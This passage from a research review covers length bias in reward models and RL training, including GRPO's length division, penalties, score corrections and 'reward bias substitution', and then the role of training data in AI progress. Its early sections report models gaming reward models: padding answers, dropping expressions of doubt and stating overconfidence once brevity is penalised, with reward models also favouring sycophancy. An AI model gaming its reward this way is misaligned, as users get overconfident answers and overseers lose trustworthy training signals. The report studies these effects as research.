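When the length penalty is subtracted from the reward, the useless answer scores higher. GR3 instead multiplies the reward by a factor that is larger for shorter answers, so a bad answer gains little from being short. A milder subtracted penalty would have avoided the problem in this example, but Li and colleagues found that subtraction lowered the task reward at every strength they tried. They set GR3's α in a short trial at the start of training, choosing the largest value that almost always leaves a top-scoring answer of average length with an advantage of at least zero.

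### Dividing the loss by length

Answers can also grow longer when no reward model is involved. In reasoning training, a program typically scores a correct final answer 1 and anything else 0, so padding does not directly raise the score. Even so, the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early model trained this way, became steadily longer, and many people took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found another cause in the GRPO formula, which divides each answer's contribution to the loss by the answer's length in tokens.

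Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1. If one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000, each token receives a push of −0.01 in the first and only −0.001 in the second. Training therefore discourages the long wrong answer less, which favours longer answers when a model can't solve a problem. Among correct answers, training favours shorter ones, because each of their tokens gets a larger push upwards.

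Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, and found the same division by length in all of them, although PPO's formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining. In pretraining, every stretch of text has the same length, so dividing by it doesn't change what the model learns.

Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right") corrects this by dividing by a constant instead. It also drops the division by the group's standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. In tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, answers became longer under both methods while the reward was rising. After the reward levelled off, they kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO, so some of the growth came from GRPO's formula. Wrong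 answers on the benchmarks were also much shorter under Dr. GRPO.

Other researchers confirm the direction of the effect but disagree about its size. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that models trained on both correct and incorrect answers write longer answers than models trained only on correct ones. In *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO lengthened wrong answers to school mathematics problems from 281 to 295 tokens and left correct ones at 212. The change is small, and the sample was only 100 problems. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias matters little in GRPO because correct and incorrect answers roughly balance. In a variant called GSPO, correct answers dominate the updates, so the same division makes answers shorter.

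The division probably doesn't explain why Qwen3-8B's chat answers doubled in length. The version of GRPO that Li and colleagues write down omits it, so the reward model is the likelier cause.

### Penalties and balanced data

Singhal and colleagues tried several remedies, and none worked on all three datasets. When they changed the reinforcement learning stage by penalising length, discarding long answers or strengthening the divergence penalty, answers were still longer than the starting model's, and in several cases the reward did not rise. Rescaling the rewards was the most successful of these changes on WebGPT, where it cut the average answer from 230 to 128 tokens with almost no loss in the judges' preferences. On RLCD, answers from a model trained this way won only 41% of comparisons with those from ordinary training.

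They also balanced the preference data, removing pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. This worked very well on Stack, where the trained model wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than before reward training, and won 57% of comparisons with the ordinary version. On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation between reward and length, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, because it had relied mostly on length. On RLCD, the correlation fell only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.62.

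Zhang and colleagues combine a milder form of balancing with a length term in the reward model's loss. They subtract ρ times the difference in length during training, then subtract the same amount again when they use the scores. A sufficiently flexible reward model could learn to add that amount back during training, and its final scores would then be the same as those of a model trained without the term. The balanced sampling is therefore the more convincing part of their method.

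### Correcting the scores afterwards

Retraining a reward model is expensive, so some methods adjust its scores instead. The simplest subtracts a fixed amount for each character. A more flexible one, local regression, estimates how the reward typically changes with length and removes that trend. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), regression of this kind raised the average score of 33 reward models by 3.11 points on RewardBench, which tests whether they pick the better answer.

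Shinoda and colleagues measured a trade-off that is not visible in average scores. The table shows how often one reward model, FsfairX, picked the better answer. The last two columns come from RM-Bench, where the better answer has the more elaborate style in the easy part and the plainer style in the hard part.

| Correction | Better answer is longer | Better answer is shorter | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard |
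|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 77.9% | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| Fixed penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% | 82.4% | 59.6% |
| Local regression | 93.5% | 86.0% | 59.6% | 80.1% |
| Neuron method | 95.3% | 78.0% | 89.0% | 49.0% |

On RM-Bench, local regression largely reversed the bias instead of removing it. The neuron method, which Shinoda and colleagues developed, finds the neurons whose activity follows length, bold text and similar features, and holds each one at its typical value. It avoids the trade-off for this reward model, but mainly because it changes so little.

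Probe-based correction also works inside the reward model. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had a language model write wordy versions of correct answers to mathematics problems. They averaged the differences between the reward model's internal activations for the wordy and concise versions to find a direction that represents length. They then removed that direction from the activations before the reward model calculated a score.

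Of the five reward models they tested, the oldest scored wordy answers higher. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove length bias, penalised wordy answers so much that they sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. One of these newer models is the Skywork model, which Li and colleagues used in GRPO training that doubled the length of chat answers. On a broad set of prompts, its rewards still rose somewhat with length (a correlation of 0.27). A reward model can evidently penalise padding in mathematics and reward it in conversation, so a single number for its length bias is not very informative.

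The probe did fairly well in the important case of choosing among many answers to one prompt. With 64 candidates per question, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval prompts, and improved the chosen answers for four of the five reward models. On mathematics problems, accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. The method failed on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Fein and colleagues could not make the reward models less willing to accept users' wrong suggestions without also making them less willing to accept correct ones, or causing other harm.

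### Length-controlled evaluation

A judge that favors long answers can make a model with the same bias look good, so evaluation also needs a correction for length. On AlpacaEval, a language model compares each answer with one from a baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a version that adjusts for length. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), this version fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length, then estimates how often the model would win if the lengths were equal. For example, if a model wins 60% of comparisons, its log-odds of winning are 0.41. If its longer answers account for 0.30 of this, the remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win rate of about 53%.

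Correcting win rates for answer length raised their rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on votes by human users, from 0.93 to 0.98. But the corrected win rate can still be gamed. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), the same model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending only on how long the researchers told it to make its answers.

### When one bias replaces another

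Most of these remedies aim at length alone. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, published in May, showed that a model under pressure to be brief can find another way to please the reward model. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and the same Skywork reward model, subtracting a penalty for each token. They used three strengths of penalty, including zero, with four runs for each. As the penalty rose from zero to its highest value, the results changed as follows:

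| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence that the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with open questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Reward training without the penalty did not change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage.

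This probably happens because reward models already give expressions of doubt lower scores, and a length penalty discourages them further because they add words. Fein and colleagues found that adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Length is also linked to flattery. In 14,375 responses by eight models to Reddit users who asked whether they had behaved badly, those that took the user's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for the model and the prompt. In the GRPO runs, however, sycophancy did not change significantly.

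The evidence that the penalty did harm is good, but the explanation is less certain. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 points. Some of that fall may come from shorter answers leaving out useful reasoning or facts, which would be ordinary overcorrection and not a new bias. The experiment also used one small model and a subtractive penalty. Li and colleagues do not report stated confidence for GR3, so it is unclear whether their method avoids the problem.

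The usual tests would not have revealed it. Developers typically check a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers, but reinforcement learning then produces different answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed collection can be used to distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one. In their proof, four starting models share the same reward model, correction and test results, yet training ends well for some and badly for others. They also re-tested the local regression method with five reward models. Across all prompts, the method cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, which training compares, four of the five models now scored shorter answers higher, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before the correction.

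A survey of 30 published works on such corrections found none that reported enough to rule out substitution. It recommends using the corrected reward to train a model briefly or to choose the best of many answers, then measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness.

### When longer answers are better

Some questions need long answers, so even a perfect correction would leave reward partly dependent on length. In one of Li and colleagues' comparisons, ordinary GRPO scored 41.0% on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam. Training with a fixed limit of 4,000 tokens lowered the score to 32.5%, but lowered it by less than a point on the easier MATH500 problems. GR3, which compares each answer with others to the same problem, scored 44.0% on AIME with about 8,800 tokens per answer, a third fewer than GRPO.

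Longer reasoning improves accuracy only up to a point. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three small models with different kinds and strengths of length control. In many of their tests, accuracy rose with length, then levelled off or fell. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with about 6,600 tokens per answer, but 19.5% with over 12,000.

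They also asked each model the same question many times and checked whether its most frequent answer was correct. By this measure, models kept improving with length even when their average accuracy had stopped rising. Here is an invented case with ten attempts at each of two problems:

| | Correct on problem A | Correct on problem B | Average accuracy | Most frequent answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
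| Shorter reasoning | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 (6 others share one wrong answer) | 60% | On 1 of 2 problems |
| Longer reasoning | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 (the others all differ) | 50% | On 2 of 2 problems |

Longer reasoning makes the model's most common answer more likely to be right, but it also gives each attempt more chances to go wrong. The best length therefore depends on how people use the model. Someone who runs the model many times and takes the most common answer may want longer reasoning than someone who asks once.

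When a program can check correctness, developers can also use length only as a tie-breaker. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, found that in two popular sets of training problems, a model's eight attempts at a problem were all correct or all wrong more than half the time. GRPO provides no training signal from such a group because every advantage is zero. When all eight attempts were correct, the researchers added a reward based on relative length. This made the model's reasoning more efficient without lowering overall performance. Padding could not make up for a mistake because the reward applied only when every answer in the group was correct.

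## The record of released models and datasets

Most experiments so far used models that researchers trained for the purpose. The models people use are far larger, and their developers rarely publish the data or the comparisons that would show how much the data contributed. The public record consists mainly of token counts and general descriptions, along with a few attempts to work backwards from the models' performance.

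### Token counts

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 is still one of the more informative disclosures. OpenAI trained the model on 300 billion tokens, of which 60% came from filtered Common Crawl, 22% from pages that Reddit users had linked to, 16% from books and 3% from Wikipedia. It used less than half of the Common Crawl text but repeated Wikipedia. DeepMind later repeated Wikipedia for Chinchilla too. These reports usually give no more direct indication of data quality than source percentages like these.

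In 2023, OpenAI left the size and composition of GPT-4's dataset out of its technical report, citing competition and safety. Developers who release their models' weights usually still give a total:

| Model | Developer | Year | Parameters (used per token, if fewer) | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion |
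| Llama 2 | Meta | 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 2024 | 671 billion (37 billion) | 14.8 trillion |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | 2025 | 109 billion (17 billion) | about 40 trillion |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 2025 | 400 billion (17 billion) | about 22 trillion |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 2025 | 235 billion (22 billion) | 36 trillion |
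| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 2025 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | 15.5 trillion |

The number of training tokens rose 120-fold from GPT-3 to Qwen3, but the figures are only roughly comparable. On a sample of English text, Llama 2's tokenizer averaged 3.17 characters per token and Llama 3's averaged 3.94. At those rates, Llama 3.1's 15.6 trillion tokens would be about 19.4 trillion Llama 2 tokens. The Llama 4 totals also include images.

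A higher token count doesn't reliably mean a better model. Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on nearly twice as many tokens as Llama 4 Maverick, and both models use the same number of parameters per token. Maverick still did better on Meta's benchmarks, most likely because it has almost four times as many parameters in total.

The same reports mostly describe quality with adjectives. DeepSeek called its training tokens "diverse and high-quality". Meta gave more detail for Llama 3, describing its filters and reporting that about half the tokens were general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages. But these details don't show whether Meta's tokens were better than DeepSeek's, because each company judged its text with its own classifiers and small trial runs.

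### What European law counts

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. For text, the developer ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. A model trained on 2 billion tokens gets the same tick as one trained on 2 trillion. The template has no field for quality, though the developer also lists types and sources of data, including the largest web domains, and describes how it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

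The EU AI Act's main threshold is 10^25 training operations. The law presumes that a model above this threshold is capable enough to pose a systemic risk, which brings extra duties. At six operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters exceeds the threshold after about 16.7 trillion tokens, regardless of the quality of the data.

One annex lists criteria the Commission may use to classify a model as risky without relying on the threshold. They include "the quality or size of the data set, for example measured through tokens", but tokens, the only measure suggested, measure size. Another annex requires developers to document how they cleaned and filtered their data, but that document goes to regulators on request and not to the public.

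A compute threshold can miss capable models if developers learn to train them with less compute. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law on frontier models. Some of them had advanced the frontier. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. It's still unclear how much came from data, because researchers often use "algorithmic progress" for anything that lets a model reach the same ability with less compute, including better data.

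### Retraining six years of recipes and datasets

In an experiment published in September 2026, two researchers tried to separate the contribution of training data from that of model recipes (the network design, training method and settings). They chose one public recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, which imitates the collection of Reddit-linked pages used to train GPT-2, to the heavily filtered Ultra-FineWeb. They then trained old recipes on new data and new recipes on old data, with compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 operations.

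Every run used the same tokenizer, and the pair tuned the learning rate for most of the recipes. For each combination and budget, they tried several model sizes and kept the one with the lowest loss on held-out text from the same dataset. Loss is a suitable measure for that choice because all the candidates trained on the same kind of text.

The ranking of datasets would have depended heavily on the choice of test text, so the researchers used OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They took the score that the older dataset or recipe reached with a given compute budget and found the smallest budget at which the newer one matched it. At 10^19 operations, newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. A score that took 10^19 operations with the 2019 data took about 8 × 10^17 with the 2025 data.

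These gains came almost entirely from better selection of text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a budget of 10^19 operations is enough to train on about 5.8 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText, the smallest dataset, has about 9 billion, so the larger size of the later datasets brought no benefit at this scale.

The two factors also can't simply be multiplied, which would give a 44-fold saving in compute. When the pair compared the 2019 recipe and data directly with those of 2025, the saving was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Across all 49 combinations of recipe and data, adding a fixed effect for the recipe to one for the data explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores, so the pair consider the gains mostly independent. That may hold for the scores, but a large part of the two compute savings seems to overlap.

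The ten OLMES benchmarks probably favour the newer data. Wang and colleagues used nine of them to compare Ultra-FineWeb with its predecessors, and they had chosen Ultra-FineWeb's reference text by its effect on benchmark scores. The Pile, which contains medical papers, court opinions, patents and computer code, came out well behind OpenWebText, but a test of legal or programming knowledge might have reversed the order. The factor of 12.0 is therefore good evidence that dataset builders became much better at improving scores on general-knowledge and common-sense questions, but weaker evidence that data quality improved in any wider sense.

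The experiments were also small, with the largest compute budget about a fifty-millionth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The pair warn that the gain from data may shrink in larger models, which are harmed less by low-quality text and need more text than strict filters leave. The Stanford forecast that filters will eventually stop helping rests on similar reasoning. Small runs may also understate the value of recipes, because much of the work on model design since 2019 has gone into keeping very large training runs stable, which small models hardly need.

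### Epoch AI's reading of the wider record

Other researchers have estimated software progress from released models by recording when each one appeared, how much compute it used and how well it scored. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, which gives its author's views and not necessarily the group's, reviews these estimates for pretraining. They range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including error bars. The author's best guess, which also covers later training stages, is that the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

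Better algorithms alone are unlikely to explain a tenfold gain in efficiency each year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, which at that rate would imply a millionfold gain, yet the two networks are recognisably similar. Most of the gain may come from data, an argument due mainly to the researcher Beren Millidge. Developers have moved from barely curated web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. They also buy training data, and Surge AI, one supplier, had revenue of over a billion dollars.

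Training on another model's output can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, a small early language model, kept 97% of the ability of the larger model it learned from and took 3% of the compute. That figure leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, so the saving applies only to a developer who already has one. Another reason for doubt is that some studies tried to exclude models trained this way and still found very fast progress.

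The rival explanation is that a few algorithms improve efficiency more as compute grows. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If the trend continued to 10^23, improvements of this kind would together raise efficiency by a factor of more than 20,000, almost all of it from the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between parameters and tokens. A developer could then gain efficiency every year by using more compute, without inventing new algorithms.

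This extrapolation covers at least five orders of magnitude and still gives only 2.23-fold a year, well short of ten. The author concludes that both explanations matter but that neither is clearly sufficient. Data seems the better explanation for the most recent year the essay covers, when models improved without much growth in training compute.

The September experiment disagrees with the other account partly because the two comparisons include different changes. The experiment started from GPT-2, which is already a transformer, and used the best model size for every recipe. It therefore left out the switch to transformers and the adoption of Chinchilla's advice on model size, the two changes that dominate the other account. Its finding that data mattered about three times as much as recipes applies to the remaining changes.

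The historical estimates also have problems. The author assumed in an earlier paper that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that progress could be as much as nine times slower without that assumption, which the author calls potentially devastating. Estimates from released models also cannot isolate the effect of data while developers keep both their datasets and their compute secret.

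### The loss on OpenAI's code

In November 2026, OpenAI published pretraining losses that it had measured on a fixed, held-out sample of its own computer code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The average probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the break and about 17% a year after it.

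The Chinchilla formula would not predict such an acceleration if parameters and tokens grew steadily. When both increase by the same factor every year, the formula's two loss terms shrink by a smaller amount each time. An acceleration means compute grew faster or the constants changed, and better methods and better data can both change the constants.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays a concern that the curve may not correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. Suppose one tokenizer cuts a passage into 300 tokens and a model's loss is 0.90 per token, for a total surprisal of 270. If another tokenizer cuts the passage into 270 tokens and the total stays the same, the loss is 1.00, although the prediction is no worse. That difference is over 40% of the fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for a recent model. The philosopher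 Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of the curve could be a measurement artefact, which thezvi doubts. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small.

Microsoft avoided the tokenizer problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's sample with OpenAI's tokenizer. The model's loss was 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. For other companies, Microsoft's AI chief Mustafa Suleyman proposed bits per byte, which divides the total surprisal by the text's length in bytes. Both versions of the 1,200-byte passage come to 0.32 bits per byte. This measure would make losses comparable between developers, but they would still have to agree on a test text.

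### Whether better data caused the acceleration

OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. It does not name data as a cause. Long-term research could well include work on datasets, but OpenAI gives no breakdown. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly attributes the fall to OpenAI applying two years of accumulated research at once and catching up on compute, after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. That fits the timing of the fall, since OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026 as the product of two years of research.

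The choice of test text makes it harder to rule out training data as the cause of a lower loss. A developer who raises the share of code in the training mix will usually get a lower loss on code, even if the model becomes no better at anything else. OpenAI concedes that its code sample is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what those models trained on. The same caution should apply to newer models if their training mixes contain more code, but OpenAI has not published those mixes.

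METR used access to Anthropic's internal records to look for the causes of a different acceleration, in test scores. Luisa Rodriguez summarises the findings in the podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* She says that progress roughly doubled in speed from about October 2025, and that METR's best guess is that 80% of the speed-up comes from AI helping with the research. She also says that a large collection of new data might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind the 80% figure. AI systems that help with research may also be improving the datasets, which would make data part of the mechanism without making it the original cause.

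Pretraining loss also misses the data that developers buy or build for later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December and pointed out that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, compared losses with an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. These are the figures for OpenAI's models, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

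| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored 12 points below o3. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also had almost the same loss, but they scored 130, 133 and 140.

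According to Epoch AI's essay, OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, including reinforcement learning environments. A better set of mathematics problems could greatly raise a model's capability score without changing its pretraining loss.
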